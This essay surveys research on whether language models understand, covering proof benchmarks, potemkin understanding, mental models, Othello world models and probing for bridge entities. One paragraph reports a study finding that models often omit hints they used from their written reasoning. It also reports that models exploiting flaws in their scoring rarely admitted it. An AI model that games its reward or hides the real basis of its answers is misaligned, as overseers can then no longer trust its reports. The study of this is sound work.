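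Some drop in success is inevitable when a task has more steps. An exercise has between eight and nine steps on average, and a model that proved each one independently with a probability of 87.9% would complete about a third of such exercises. Both leading models did worse than that. They had to find the intermediate claims themselves, which requires a plan, and fit the whole proof into 8,192 tokens, the same limit they had for a single step. The token limit may account for much of the shortfall. Xie and colleagues warn against treating the steps as an easier version of the same task.

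We should also be careful about treating the high scores on steps as evidence of understanding. The prompt supplies the claim and the facts that lead up to it, so a model can prove a step without knowing why the solution needs it. A student could likewise defend one line of a proof without understanding the proof as a whole.

### Finding faults in a proof

Someone who follows an argument should notice when it goes wrong. In *Evaluating Research-Level Math Proofs via Strict Step-Level Verification*, Sun (2026) collected 21 research-level proofs that experts had already assessed, judging ten of them invalid. A model that read each proof as a whole caught eight of the ten. The two it missed were written in a careful and rigorous style but contained false mathematics in an area where the model's knowledge was weak.

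Sun then had the model expand every step, listing which parts came from the proof, which came from the literature, and which were trivial. If the model couldn't write a valid expansion, it treated the step as suspect. This procedure rejected all ten invalid proofs but failed to verify three of the eleven valid ones. One of the three relied on a property of groups called linearity, which specialists in that field take for granted. The model lacked knowledge of this convention and did not add the assumption.

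The model did nearly the opposite of an expert who overlooks a misprint because she knows what the line is for. It did well to find that the step needed linearity, but it lacked the background to see that every intended reader would assume it. With only 21 proofs, the exact figures mean little, but the two missed errors suggest that reading a proof as a whole relies partly on recognising familiar facts and a familiar style.

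Problems written in abstract symbols give models much less to recognise. Arkoudas and Batzoglou (2026), in *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism*, gave 24 models problems in pure logic, using a proof language small enough to fit in a short prompt. The models had to write proofs, check them, and restore parts that the researchers had hidden. Scores varied widely, with GPT-4.1 scoring 35% and Gemini 2.5 Pro 94% on one proof-writing task. Arkoudas and Batzoglou report that the strongest models often have a good strategy for a proof but make mistakes in carrying it out.

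They also found that models often use an invalid inference in a proof and then reject the same inference on its own. Such a model has some ability to recognise the error but doesn't apply that ability reliably while writing. A tester who only asked it to judge inferences would overrate it, and one who only marked its proofs might conclude that it didn't know the rule.

### Questions that teachers ask about proofs

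Mathematics teachers have the same problem with students, who can often reproduce a proof they haven't understood. Juan Pablo Mejía-Ramos and colleagues (2012), in *An assessment model for proof comprehension in undergraduate mathematics*, set out seven types of question to put to a student who has just read a proof. Three are about particular lines and four about the proof as a whole. Here is how they might look for the Jacobian counterexample:

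| Type of question | Example | A good answer |
|---|---|---|
| Meaning of terms | What would an inverse of the map do? | Send every output back to the point it came from. |
| Logical status | Why is one map enough? | The conjecture covers all such maps, so one exception refutes it. |
| Justification | Why do the three points matter? | They have the same output, so no inverse can exist. |
| Summary | How does the argument go? | The map passes the local test but sends different points to one place. |
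| Structure | Which parts are independent? | The determinant calculation and the three points. |
| Transfer | What about four dimensions? | Add a fourth coordinate and leave it unchanged. |
| Illustration | Where does the map send (0, 1, 0)? | To (4, 1, 0). |

ProofGap tests justification almost exclusively. Sun's procedure also tests justification, and the logic problems with hidden parts come closer to testing structure. Questions about summary and transfer better show whether a reader understands the proof as a whole, but they are harder to mark by machine, which may be why people who test language models prefer the other kinds. Transfer questions are especially useful because a memorised explanation of the original proof may not contain the answer.

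The table also shows a limit of these questions. A careful student could answer all seven from the formulas alone and still find the map as miraculous as Tao did. She would understand why it refutes the conjecture but not how anyone could have come up with it. If Avigad and Hamami and Morris are right that knowing this matters to understanding, a teacher or tester should add an eighth question about why anyone would try this map.

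### Defining a concept and using it

All of these questions were designed for people. A few good answers from a student justify concluding that she understands the material, because students tend to misunderstand things in familiar ways. In *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*, Marina Mancoridis and colleagues (2025) argue that the same inference may fail for a model.

Their argument can be put in terms of examples. Let f* be the correct way of sorting examples into those that fit a concept and those that don't, and let F be all the ways in which people sort them, including their mistakes. A keystone set S is a small set of questions that separates the correct way from all the human mistakes:

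if f is in F and f(x) = f*(x) for every x in S, then f = f*

Suppose that people who misunderstand the ABAB rhyme scheme always confuse it with AABB. You could then test whether someone understands ABAB by asking them to classify one well-chosen verse. But a model might misunderstand the scheme in a way that no person would, so a correct answer from it would be weak evidence of understanding. Mancoridis and colleagues call this false appearance of understanding a potemkin, after the fake villages that a Russian minister supposedly built to impress Catherine the Great. In their best-known example, GPT-4o explained ABAB correctly, completed a poem with a word that didn't rhyme, and then correctly said that it didn't rhyme.

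Mancoridis and colleagues tested seven models on 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology. The models defined the concepts correctly 94.2% of the time. For the concepts they defined correctly, their failure rates were 55% for classifying examples and 40% each for producing and editing them. Guessing is right half the time on a yes-or-no question, so the researchers doubled the classification error rate to make 100% correspond to guessing. Before this adjustment, the error rate was roughly 27%.

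The argument's premise about people is weak. Students often recite a definition and then misapply it, which is partly why real examinations rarely test only definitions. Ryle's pupil, similarly, could recite a rule of inference without being able to follow it. If a correct definition doesn't guarantee understanding in people, it was never a good keystone, and the models' failures are less peculiar than the name suggests.

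A model could also understand what ABAB means and still fail to complete a rhyme, because it has to find a word with the right sound and meaning while working with written tokens, not sounds. This explanation is weaker when the model afterwards recognises its own mistake, as GPT-4o did.

The models that Mancoridis and colleagues tested are now old, and newer ones may well score higher, but the inconsistency persists. Arkoudas and Batzoglou report the same phenomenon in formal logic, where even top-tier models with high scores use an inference in one place and reject it in another. Their finding doesn't depend on any assumption about people, because it compares a model only with itself. It also avoids most disputes about whether an example fits a concept, since an inference in their small logical language is either valid or not.

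Testers should therefore ask a model both to define a rule and to apply it, and they should vary the application. A model that states the rule, uses it in an unfamiliar problem and rejects a misuse of it gives much stronger evidence of understanding than a model that does only one of these.

### Whether the written steps produced the answer

A written derivation can also mislead a tester because some of its steps may be recalled rather than inferred. Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Diagnosing Memorization in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning One Token at a Time*, studied this in OLMo 2, whose training text is public. For each token in a faulty step, they compared the probabilities of the model's 20 most likely tokens with how often each follows the same words in the training text. In one case the model had to count how often "pitanga", a fruit, appeared in a list. The answer was six, but the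 model wrote "appearing 5 times", and "appearing 5" is a common phrase in its training text.

Familiar phrases of this kind were the strongest influence on up to 67% of the wrong tokens. This is a correlation, and a model trained to predict text will match the frequencies in that text to some extent even when it reasons well. The same work's comparison of tasks is easier to interpret. OLMo 2 capitalised book titles correctly 87.5% of the time when it answered directly, but only 26.7% of the time when it wrote out steps. It had apparently memorised the titles, and the steps added opportunities for error. When the capitalisation rule was unusual and the model had no memorised result to use, writing out steps raised its score slightly, from 47.8% to 53.1%.

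The steps may also leave out what decided the answer. Claude's account of carrying the 1 when it added 36 and 59 was a small example. In 2025 Anthropic tested this in Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek's R1 by adding a hint about the answer to the question. *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* reports that when a model used the hint, the rate at which its written reasoning mentioned it was often below 20%. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic study finds language models often hide their reasoning process*, models that had learned to exploit flaws in their scoring mentioned doing so in fewer than 2% of cases.

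Written reasoning still has some value as evidence despite these results. A comment on the forum post that announced the study objects that using a hint takes so little computation that the model can do it in a single pass, without writing anything. A long derivation can depend more on the writing. GPT-4o answered far more chained questions correctly when it could write out its steps, so the writing must have helped it reach the answers. The harder a problem is for a model to solve without writing, the more its written steps are likely to matter to the answer. A tester therefore learns less from the written steps of stronger models, which can do more of a derivation internally and need to write down less of it.

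## Mental models and world models as tests of understanding

When a model does much of its reasoning without writing it down, a tester may learn more from its mistakes than from its written steps. Psychologists have the same difficulty with people. Johnson-Laird and Savary point out in *Illusory inferences* (1999) that people who think aloud over a logic problem mention which premise they are considering, but not how they get from it to a conclusion. Psychologists therefore look at which problems people get wrong, and ask which theory of reasoning predicts those errors. Researchers have since applied this method to neural networks, and have borrowed one of the theories, Johnson-Laird's theory of mental models.

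### Reading a conclusion off a model

Suppose A is above B, and B is above C. Most people see at once that A is above C, although neither premise mentions A and C together. Until about 1980, most psychologists explained this by a mental logic, a set of formal rules like those in a logic textbook. A reasoner would need a rule for "above":

if x is above y and y is above z, then x is above z

She could replace x, y and z with A, B and C and reach the conclusion from the form of the sentences alone.

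Johnson-Laird (2010), in *Mental models and human reasoning*, argues that people instead use the meaning of the premises to build a mental model, a representation of a situation in which the premises are true. Here the model is a column:

```
A
B
C
```

A is above C in the column, so the reasoner can read the conclusion off the model. Johnson-Laird calls such a model iconic, because its parts stand in the same relations as the things they represent. An iconic model doesn't have to be a visual image. People reason more slowly about relations that are easy to picture, such as "dirtier than", probably because the picture adds irrelevant detail.

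To check that the conclusion follows, the reasoner can look for a counterexample, an arrangement that fits the premises but not the conclusion. The column has no counterexample. But in an example from *Differences between Spatial and Visual Mental Representations*, A is to the left of B and B is to the right of C. The order could be A, C, B or C, A, B, so nothing follows about the order of A and C. A reasoner who stops at the first model will draw a conclusion anyway. Similarly, many people who hear that Al is a blood relative of Ben and that Ben is a blood relative of Cath conclude that Al and Cath are blood relatives, but Al and Cath could be Ben's parents.

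The two theories disagree about which problems should be hard. Suppose the premises put A to the left of B and B to the left of C, with D in front of A and E in front of C. A reasoner who uses rules must infer that A is to the left of C before she can work out where D is relative to E. If E is in front of B instead, she can skip that step, so the problem should be easier. Both problems fit a single layout, and Johnson-Laird reports no reliable difference in difficulty between them. Problems that fit two layouts were much harder, even when they didn't need the extra step. In another experiment, about 75% of Princeton students drew the right conclusion from a pair of "either/or" premises that left two possibilities open, but fewer than 30% did so when a similar pair left five.

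Mental logic also faces a version of Lewis Carroll's regress. Before applying a rule, a reasoner has to work out the logical form of an everyday sentence, which can itself take reasoning. A reasoner who uses mental models still needs the ability to infer, because they have to build the column and notice where A is. But the mental model theory suggests that this ability consists of building and inspecting models rather than having more rules.

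### An error that the theory predicts

Only one of these statements about a hand of cards is true:

- There is a king or an ace, or both.
- There is a queen or an ace, or both.
- There is a jack or a ten, or both.

In one experiment, 95% of people said there could be an ace in the hand. They were wrong, because an ace would make both of the first two statements true.

Johnson-Laird explains the mistake with what he calls the principle of truth. To save effort, people represent what is true in each possibility and leave out what is false. They suppose that the first statement is true and imagine a hand with a king, an ace or both. They overlook that the second statement must then be false, so the hand has neither a queen nor an ace. People got only 15% of such problems right, compared with 91% of similar problems in which leaving out what is false doesn't lead to a wrong answer.

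Johnson-Laird discovered these illusions by accident. A program that simulated his theory drew a conclusion about kings and aces from its mental models, but its complete list of possibilities showed that the conclusion was invalid. He searched for a bug, then checked the problem by hand and found that there wasn't one. He and Savary then gave 16 Princeton students two illusory problems and two control problems. Every student drew the predicted wrong conclusion both times, with an average confidence of 4.4 out of 5. On the controls, 88% and 100% of the answers were right, with an average confidence of 4.3. These problems used "if" and "or else", which people may interpret in more than one way, so the problem with three statements is cleaner evidence.

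### What a pattern of errors can show

Correct answers reveal little about how someone reasons, because every sound method gives the same answers. People who used valid rules would sometimes make mistakes, but we would expect more of them on longer problems, not the same confident mistake from nearly everyone on a short one. Adding an invalid rule to mental logic wouldn't explain these illusions either. *Reasoning about possibilities* points out that rules for the illusions would be inconsistent with the rules for valid inferences.

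Inferring a method from errors is still risky, because rival theories can predict the same mistakes. Language models also learn from text by people who make these mistakes, so a model could have picked up a human fallacy the same way it picks up a turn of phrase. Small networks that have never seen human writing avoid this second problem.

### Putting items in order

In *Relational reasoning and inductive bias in transformers and large language models*, Geerts, Liu and colleagues (2025) trained two-layer transformers to compare images that had a hidden order, from A at the top to G at the bottom. In the main experiments, they trained the models only on neighbouring pairs, such as A and B or B and C, then tested them on pairs such as B and E, which require a transitive inference like the one about the column.

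In one version, the order never changed, so the network could store it in its parameters. In the others, each prompt used a new order and listed the neighbouring pairs.

| What the network practised | Above chance on non-neighbours? | Better on pairs further apart? |
|---|---|---|
| One fixed order, neighbours only | Yes | Yes |
| New order in each prompt, neighbours only | Only if the pair includes A or G | No |
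| New order in each prompt, all pairs | Yes | No |
| Fitting linear formulas to examples in the prompt | Yes | Yes |

The last column describes the symbolic distance effect, which psychologists have found in people and many animals. The effect is easy to explain if the network gives each item a number, or rank. Items far apart in the order have very different ranks, so small errors matter less. To get the neighbours right, the network needs rank(A) > rank(B) and rank(B) > rank(C), and rank(A) > rank(C) then follows from the ordering of numbers. The ranks work like Johnson-Laird's column, since the network can read off the conclusion without a rule of transitivity. The network in the second row instead looked for the same pair in the prompt and copied the answer, which fails when the prompt doesn't contain that pair.

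On two-hop questions, models usually combined facts more easily when the facts were in the prompt. The fixed order gives the opposite result, but comparing B and E is more like comparing two ages than answering a two-hop question, because the network can look up both ranks at once. Small networks also learned to compare ages.

The network with the fixed order may still not understand transitivity. Tennis results, for instance, are not always transitive, since A can beat B and B can beat C while C beats A. The training data on neighbouring pairs is the same whether or not the relation is transitive, and a network that places all the items on a line will rank A above C in both cases. Geerts and colleagues therefore treat the result as evidence of what a network tends to learn, not of a capability.

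They also gave seven language models verbal comparisons, some of them false, such as a goldfish being larger than a dolphin and a dolphin larger than a whale. The models could answer only yes or no. Six of the seven did better when told to imagine the items on a number line than when told to imagine them on a circle, where "larger" can lead back to the starting point. The difference was greatest when the order given in the premises contradicted the models' prior knowledge or was unrelated to it.

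### Two methods with opposite errors

A reasoner can also solve these problems by going from premise to premise. In *Geometric and algebraic inference in humans and neural networks*, Russin, Kim and colleagues (2026) call this the algebraic strategy and using stored ranks the geometric strategy. Nobody needs to reason step by step to know that windmills are larger than toasters. But if people learn that Leo is taller than Max and Owen is taller than Zoe, and then that Owen is shorter than Max, most have to go through Max and Owen to work out whether Leo is taller than Zoe.

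Distant pairs should be easier to compare using stored ranks but harder using a chain of premises, because each extra step is another chance to go wrong. Russin and colleagues tested this on 40 people, who first learned one order of seven items with feedback. People did better with distant pairs when the items were familiar, but when the items were new and they had to work out the order from premises on the screen, they did worse with distant pairs and took longer over them. Small transformers showed the same reversal, although the researchers had trained them in advance to write intermediate steps.

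The commercial and open language models had no such training. The researchers asked them to compare familiar things, such as countries by population, and then to compare invented people by heights described in the prompt. For 15 of the 18 models, accuracy rose with distance for the familiar things but fell for the invented people. When the models could reason in writing, 18 of 19 needed more written reasoning for the invented people than for the familiar things, and more still for the distant pairs.

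These patterns are good evidence about how the models answer, because we would have no reason to expect either pattern if the models stored a separate entry for each pair. The results for countries aren't evidence of transitive inference, though, because a model may have learned each country's population directly instead of working out the order from pairs. The results for invented people are better evidence, since the models could get the order only from the prompt.

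Russin and colleagues also made the two strategies conflict by giving a small transformer a prompt that reversed a familiar order. When the transformer answered immediately, it usually followed the old order, and its agreement with the prompt was below chance for all pairs except neighbours. With more reasoning steps it switched to the new order, and distant pairs needed the most steps. A network that answers wrongly about a changed premise may therefore be able to follow the new premises but need more steps to override the stored order.

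### Human fallacies in language models

In *Theory-Grounded Evaluation of Human-Like Fallacy Patterns in LLM Reasoning*, Richardson, Kearns and colleagues (2025) tested 38 language models for the reasoning errors that people make. They used the erotetic theory, which is related to Johnson-Laird's mental model theory and treats reasoning as answering questions. A premise such as "either P or Q" raises a question with two possible answers, and people drop one answer as soon as new information seems to favour the other.

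One of the theory's examples has two premises. The first is that either Mary has an ace and some other player has a king, or else John has a queen and some other player has a jack. The second is that Sally has a king. About 60% of people think it follows that Mary has an ace, because Sally's king matches the first alternative. It doesn't follow, because the second alternative could be the true one even if Sally has a king.

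A program generated 383 problems on which the theory predicts a fallacy. The researchers put them into invented settings, such as an alchemist's notes on whether "cosmic dust" is transmuting, so that models couldn't recall the answers. The models, all from early 2025 or before, got an average of 40.6% right, with scores ranging from 18.6% to 91.7%. Models that users rated more highly were no more accurate on these problems, but a larger share of their errors were the ones that the theory predicts for people, with a modest correlation of 0.36.

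Reversing the order of the premises often removed the fallacy, as it does with people, correcting 68% of GPT-4.5's fallacies and half of Claude 3.7 Sonnet's. In the card example, someone who hears about Sally's king first has no alternatives to drop yet. But the researchers don't claim that the models reason as people do, and they mention that stronger models may have trained on more fallacious human reasoning. The invented settings rule out recalled answers, but the models could still have learned a habit of matching a new fact to one side of an "either/or". The accuracy figures also come only from problems chosen to produce errors, so they don't measure how well the models reasoned in general.

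### Many questions about the same thing

Researchers can also test a mental model for coherence. Someone who has a good mental model of an egg will agree that the shell surrounds the yolk and deny that the yolk surrounds the shell. A language model that has only separate associations might accept both statements.

Gu, Dalvi Mishra and Clark (2022), in *Do language models have coherent mental models of everyday things?*, asked people to sketch the parts of 100 familiar objects, such as a tree or a flashlight, and how the parts relate. They turned the sketches into 11,720 true-or-false statements and put them to two models of the time, GPT-3 and Macaw. They then checked the answers against rules that hold whatever the object is. For example, if one part is above another, the second must be below the first and can't also be above it. The conditional violation rate is:

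rate = cases in which the answers break a rule ÷ cases in which the rule applies

If a model affirms ten times that one part surrounds another and contradicts itself in three of those cases, its contradiction rate is 30%. The two models had rates of 19% and 43%, and were 54–59% accurate. Answering "true" every time would have scored 59%, since 6,894 of the statements are true.

Gu and colleagues then added a program that chose the most probable set of answers that broke no rules. This removed all the contradictions and raised accuracy by 16–20%. The models' confidence in their answers therefore contained more information about the objects than the answers did. But the researchers supplied the rules, so the improved system's consistency is not evidence that the language model had a coherent picture of the objects.

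Much stronger models have since replaced these two, but the distinction between accuracy and coherence still matters. A model's answers could be consistent but wrong, for example if they always placed the yolk around the white and the white around the shell. Later researchers turned to worlds with exact rules, where they can check every answer and, in some cases, look for a representation of the world inside the network.

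### A board inside the network

In Othello, two players take turns placing discs on an 8 × 8 board. A legal move must trap one or more of the opponent's discs between two of the player's own, and the trapped discs change colour. The legal moves therefore depend on the colour of every disc, which a list of past moves doesn't include.

*Emergent World Representations* (2022) describes Othello-GPT, a small transformer that learned to predict legal moves from such lists. Its training data did not include the board or the rules. The researchers trained a probe for each square on the network's activations, and could determine with high accuracy whether the square was black, white or empty. They then changed the activations so that the probes' outputs matched a different board, and the network's predicted moves changed accordingly. As with the swap from "spider" to "ant" in Claude, this shows that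 the network used the representation.

The original probes had to be fairly complicated. *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023) found that much simpler ones work if they test for "mine", "yours" and "empty" instead of black and white, because the network represents each disc relative to the player whose turn it is. *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (2025) repeated the work with seven model families and found more direct support for the claim that networks learn the board.

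A world model is a representation that tracks objects, their states and the rules by which the states change. According to *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025), OthelloGPT first updates its representation of the board and then uses it to find the legal moves. This is close to building a mental model and reading a conclusion off it, and is clearly more than storing a list of games. But other researchers have found that the network's computation looks more like a large collection of rules of thumb than a single procedure, so its representation of the board may be less tidy than probes suggest.

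### Testing whether the world is consistent

A language model's ability to make legal moves in a game is, on its own, weak evidence that it has a world model. *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024) shows this with a game in which players drop discs into seven columns until every column is full. If each column holds 1,000 discs, a program that picks columns at random, without keeping track of the board, makes a legal move in more than 99% of positions.

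"Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model" proposes two better tests of a network's world model, which apply to any world with a finite set of states and fixed rules for moving between them. The compression test uses two sequences that lead to the same state. Whatever can follow one can follow the other, so the network should allow the same continuations after both. The distinction test uses two sequences that lead to different states, and the network should find the continuations that are possible from one but not the other. These continuations may be many steps long, so checking only the next move can miss the difference.

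Vafa and colleagues trained transformers on directions for taxi rides in Manhattan. Each set of directions listed a start and a destination, followed by turns such as "north" or "east". They trained some transformers on only the shortest routes and another on random routes. To test whether the transformers could recover from detours, the researchers replaced each turn, with 10% probability, with a random legal one.

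| Training routes | Legal next turn | Location readable by a probe | Same state treated alike | Differences between states found | Valid routes, no detours | Valid routes, detours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest | 100% | 91% | 10% | 20% | 99% | 8% |
| Shortest, with varying traffic | 100% | 92% | 5% | 24% | 96% | 3% |
| Random | 100% | 99% | 50% | 100% | 99% | 100% |

All three networks scored very well on the older tests, and the first one found the actual shortest route 97% of the time. But it hadn't learned enough about the streets to recover from a few wrong turns. A probe can therefore decode the current location from a network's activations even when the network can't use that location flexibly.

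The researchers also tried to draw the map implied by the routes that each network produced. The map from the network trained on random routes had streets running in impossible directions and flyovers between distant places. Random mistakes don't explain this, because adding mistakes at the same rate to correct routes gave a map much closer to the real one. Yet this network handled detours almost perfectly, and still completed 97% of its routes when every turn had a 50% chance of being replaced. The compression test is very strict, since a pair of sequences fails if the network allows even one continuation after one sequence but not the other. A network can evidently fail the test half the time and still produce routes that reach their destinations.

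Two Othello networks differed in a similar way. One was trained on championship games and the other on artificially generated ones. Both did well on the older tests, but only the second did well on the new ones, and only the second could continue a game after unexpected moves. Championship players avoid most legal moves, so their games do little to teach a network which moves are legal.

The same tests work on language models when the world is a small puzzle. Suppose three people have three seats. "A is in seat 1, and B is two seats away from A" leaves only the order A, C, B. So does "C is in seat 2, and A is in seat 1". A model should therefore accept the same further statements after either description. GPT-4 solved every puzzle that fixed the whole seating, but treated equivalent sets of statements alike only 21% of the time. The best of the eight models tested, all now old, did so 53%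 of the time. People would probably not score 100% either, because the order of the premises affects their conclusions even though it doesn't change what is possible. This kind of inconsistency is a flaw in understanding a situation, but it doesn't show a complete lack of understanding.

### Taking a world model to a new task

Johannes Kepler could predict where the planets would be, but Isaac Newton's laws explained why they moved that way and applied to much else. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) asked whether a network that learns to predict orbits makes the same advance. They trained a transformer with 109 million parameters on 10 million simulated solar systems. Its predictions were almost perfect, with an R² (the share of variation the predictions accounted for) above 0.9999.

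They then trained it a little further to predict the force on each planet. By Newton's law, this force is proportional to m₁m₂/r², where m₁ and m₂ are the masses of the planet and the sun and r is the distance between them. A network that already used Newton's laws should need few examples. This network's predictions were poor, even for our own solar system. When the researchers searched for the formula that best fitted the predictions, they got a different one for each of five sets of solar systems. One was cos(cos(2.19m₁)), which doesn't depend on distance. The same search found the correct law every time for a comparison model that was given the masses, positions and velocities directly.

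That comparison is somewhat unfair to the network. A heavy planet and a light one that start from the same place at the same speed follow almost the same orbit, but the force on the heavy one is greater. The coordinates therefore reveal very little about the planet's mass, which is part of the formula. This may account for some of the strange laws. It is a weaker explanation in our own solar system, where the masses stay the same and the network was given 1% of the true forces. *From Kepler to Newton* (2026) describes the reason for the failure as unclear and sets out to find it. Vafa and colleagues mention that a different kind of network did recover Newton's law of gravity from orbits, but its designers had built his laws of motion into it.

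The researchers applied the same idea to Othello. They gave each board an arbitrary label, 0 or 1, trained a network on a few labelled games and looked at the labels it gave to other games. If the network relies on the board, it should give two games the same label when they reach the same board, and should often give them different labels when they reach different boards. On a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is uninformative, a transformer trained on 20 million games scored 0.70 on same-board games and 0.62 on different-board games. The same transformer without that training scored 0.71 and 0.84. Learning to play legal moves had not made the transformer any more likely to use the board for a new purpose.

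The network had learned to track which moves are legal. Different boards can allow the same moves, and networks tended to treat such boards alike. When the researchers trained one to draw the board, it often got some discs wrong but still drew a board with the right set of legal moves. This is consistent with the earlier experiments on Othello-GPT, in which changing the represented board changed the moves, because a network can use a representation for the task it was trained on and fail to use it for another. Avigad's list of abilities contains the same distinction, applied to a student who can follow a method in one proof but can't adapt it.

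### Why a world model may not be enough

Gupta and Pruthi use examples from philosophy to argue that a network that passed all of these tests might still lack understanding as people have it. They deny that understanding consists in having a world model, but not that AI models can understand things.

The writer and cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter imagined a computer made of dominoes that stand up again shortly after they fall. To test whether 641 is prime, someone places 641 dominoes in a row and tips the first. Falling dominoes then carry signals through loops that test possible divisors. If one divides 641, the dominoes in a "divisor" stretch fall, and otherwise those in a "prime" stretch do. Because 641 is prime, the dominoes in the divisor stretch never fall. A world model that tracks each domino can be used to explain why a particular one stays up by showing that its neighbours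 never fall and neither do theirs, but the primality of 641 is a better explanation.

Gupta and Pruthi treat a proof as another series of states, in which each line follows from earlier ones by a rule. Euclid's proof that there are infinitely many primes starts with a supposedly complete list of primes, multiplies them together and adds 1. Dividing the new number by any prime on the list leaves a remainder of 1, so the new number's prime factors are missing from the list. Tracking the states confirms that each line follows, but it doesn't explain why anyone would multiply the primes and add 1, which is the kind of thing Poincaré thought most readers want to know. A reader who sees that the aim is to find a number that no listed prime divides can also see that subtracting 1 would work, as long as the result is more than 1.

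Don Zagier's proof about sums of two squares is harder to see through. It shows that any prime p that leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 4 is the sum of two squares. Consider all triples of positive whole numbers (x, y, z) for which:

x² + 4yz = p

For p = 13, the triples are (1, 1, 3), (1, 3, 1) and (3, 1, 1). Zagier gives a complicated rule that pairs up the triples and always leaves exactly one without a partner, here (1, 1, 3), so the number of triples is odd. Swapping y and z pairs them differently. Since the number is odd, this must also leave some triple over, and it can only be one with y = z, here (3, 1, 1). For that triple p = x² + (2y)², so 13 = 3² + 2².

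Many mathematicians can check this proof easily but struggle to understand it. Gupta and Pruthi argue that a world model could verify that the first pairing leaves one triple unpaired. They say it couldn't identify that as the key step, explain why anyone would choose these triples, or state the strategy of counting one set in two ways.

Their last example is Niels Bohr's 1913 theory of the atom, in which electrons move only in certain orbits and give off light when they jump inwards. Someone can picture this without knowing what problem it was meant to solve. Heated elements give off light at a few sharp frequencies, but earlier physics predicted a continuous range. Bohr's fixed orbits explain the sharp frequencies because each jump releases a fixed amount of energy. The philosopher Karl Popper held that a person who doesn't know this problem can't understand the theory as a solution to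 it. This example is the least convincing, because a student who has never heard of the sharp frequencies, but can work out from the orbits that atoms should produce them, surely understands a good deal of the theory.

### Can abstract ideas be states too?

Gupta and Pruthi consider the obvious reply that a world model could include "641 is prime" as a state, alongside dominoes and electrons, and connect it to the states of the dominoes. Johnson-Laird thinks people use mental models for abstract relations between sets as well as for physical objects.

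They answer that if a state can be anything, including a strategy or the reason for a step, then no failure of understanding could count against the theory, because its defenders could always add another state. The explanation would also come entirely from the states, and it is circular to put understanding into them and then say that world models capture understanding.

This answer works against someone who adds a state after every failure, but not against someone who names the state in advance. Suppose a network has learned to predict the dominoes. Researchers could look for a pattern in its activations that represents "the input is prime", replace it with the pattern for "not prime", and see whether the network predicts a signal in the divisor stretch. The experiments on Othello-GPT did this with the colours of discs, and they could have failed. Researchers could also train the network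 on a machine with a different layout and see whether the network learns to predict the outcome sooner than one with no earlier training on primes.

For a proof, the state to look for would be the aim that a line serves. Hamami and Morris's tree sets out those aims, so a tester could change one and check whether the network's next line changes to suit it. But the tester would be relying on Hamami and Morris's account of proofs to decide what to look for. Gupta and Pruthi are right that the general idea of a world model doesn't specify which states matter for understanding.

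## Evidence of the connecting step inside the network

It is easier to decide what to look for inside a network when studying how it answers a two-hop question than whether it understands a proof. If a model answers "Yoko Ono" by combining the facts that John Lennon sang "Imagine" and that he was married to Ono, its activations should represent Lennon at some point. They need not if the model recalls a direct link from the song to her name.

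Researchers can therefore use internal evidence to test famous facts too, even those for which a direct link almost certainly exists. But as with the pattern for "spider" in Claude, they need both to find a representation of Lennon in the activations and to check whether the answer depends on that representation.

### Three ways to look inside

Suppose a model has to continue the prompt "The spouse of the performer of Imagine is".

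The simplest method, the logit lens, treats an intermediate layer as if it were the last. A network normally converts the activations of its last layer into a probability for each token. Researchers can apply the same conversion to an earlier layer, at the word "Imagine", and check whether "John" gets a high probability. This takes little compute, but it is crude. It scores single tokens, so "John" might refer to some other John, and an early layer may hold the information in a form that the final conversion can't decode.

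Researchers can also copy activations from one prompt into another. For example, they might run the model on "The birthplace of the performer of Space Oddity is", then copy the activations at the end of the song's title into the question about "Imagine". If the model now answers "Iman", the name of David Bowie's wife, the copied activations must have supplied Bowie, and the rest of the network must have looked up his spouse. The first prompt asks for a birthplace because activations copied from a question about a spouse might already contain "Iman", in which case the answer wouldn't be evidence of a bridge entity.

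A variant called Patchscopes reads an activation by copying it into a new prompt. The prompt is a list of names with short descriptions, such as "Syria: Syria is a country in the Middle East", and ends with a placeholder. Researchers replace the activation at the placeholder with the one they want to read. If the model then describes John Lennon, the activation represented him. Patchscopes can recover whole names, often from earlier layers than the logit lens can.

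The remaining method is to disable a component. For example, researchers can stop the last word, "is", from receiving information from "Imagine" in a few layers. If the model can no longer produce the answer, the information it needed probably travelled that way. But damage to a network can disrupt many things, so researchers also have to check what the model can still do.

### Raising recall of the bridge entity

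Yang and colleagues applied the logit lens to three Llama 2 models, with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters, using 45,595 questions of 52 types. One question asks for the mother of the singer of "Superstition", so the bridge entity is Stevie Wonder. They replaced "Superstition" with "Thriller" and checked which version of the question gave "Stevie" the higher probability partway through the layers. In each model's best layer, the version that referred to the bridge entity gave it the higher probability in 71% of comparisons for the smallest model and 78% for the largest, compared with 50% expected by chance.

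To test the second hop, they changed the activations slightly to strengthen the recall of Stevie Wonder. They then checked whether the model's answer became more like its answer to the plain question "The mother of Stevie Wonder is". If x is the activations and R(x) is the log probability of "Stevie" that the logit lens reads from them, the changed activations are:

x′ = x + α∇R(x)

The gradient ∇R(x) is the direction in which R rises fastest, and α sets the size of the change. A question counted as a success if the two answers began to converge as α rose from zero. In the best layer, this happened for 61% to 65% of questions, compared with 50% expected by chance, and larger models did no better. Both tests succeeded on about 40% of questions, compared with 25% expected by chance.

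These figures are weaker evidence than they seem. If some questions always pass the second test and the rest pass half the time by luck, a pass rate of 61% means that only 22% always pass (22% plus half of the other 78% is 61%). The test also doesn't account for the size of the effect, so a change far too small to alter the model's answer counts as a success. However, Yang and colleagues examined one layer and one position at a time, so they could have missed a connection spread over several. They suggest that the true rate may be higher.

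The results behind these averages also varied widely by type of question. For 12 of the 52 types, the largest model passed both tests at least 64% of the time, the rate expected if each hop succeeded independently 80% of the time. The model did well when the connecting step was a country, as GPT-4o later did. When the question asked for the president of the country with a certain anthem, naming the right anthem strengthened the model's recall of the country almost every time, and strengthening that recall improved the answer 82% of the time.

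### A first hop that finishes too late

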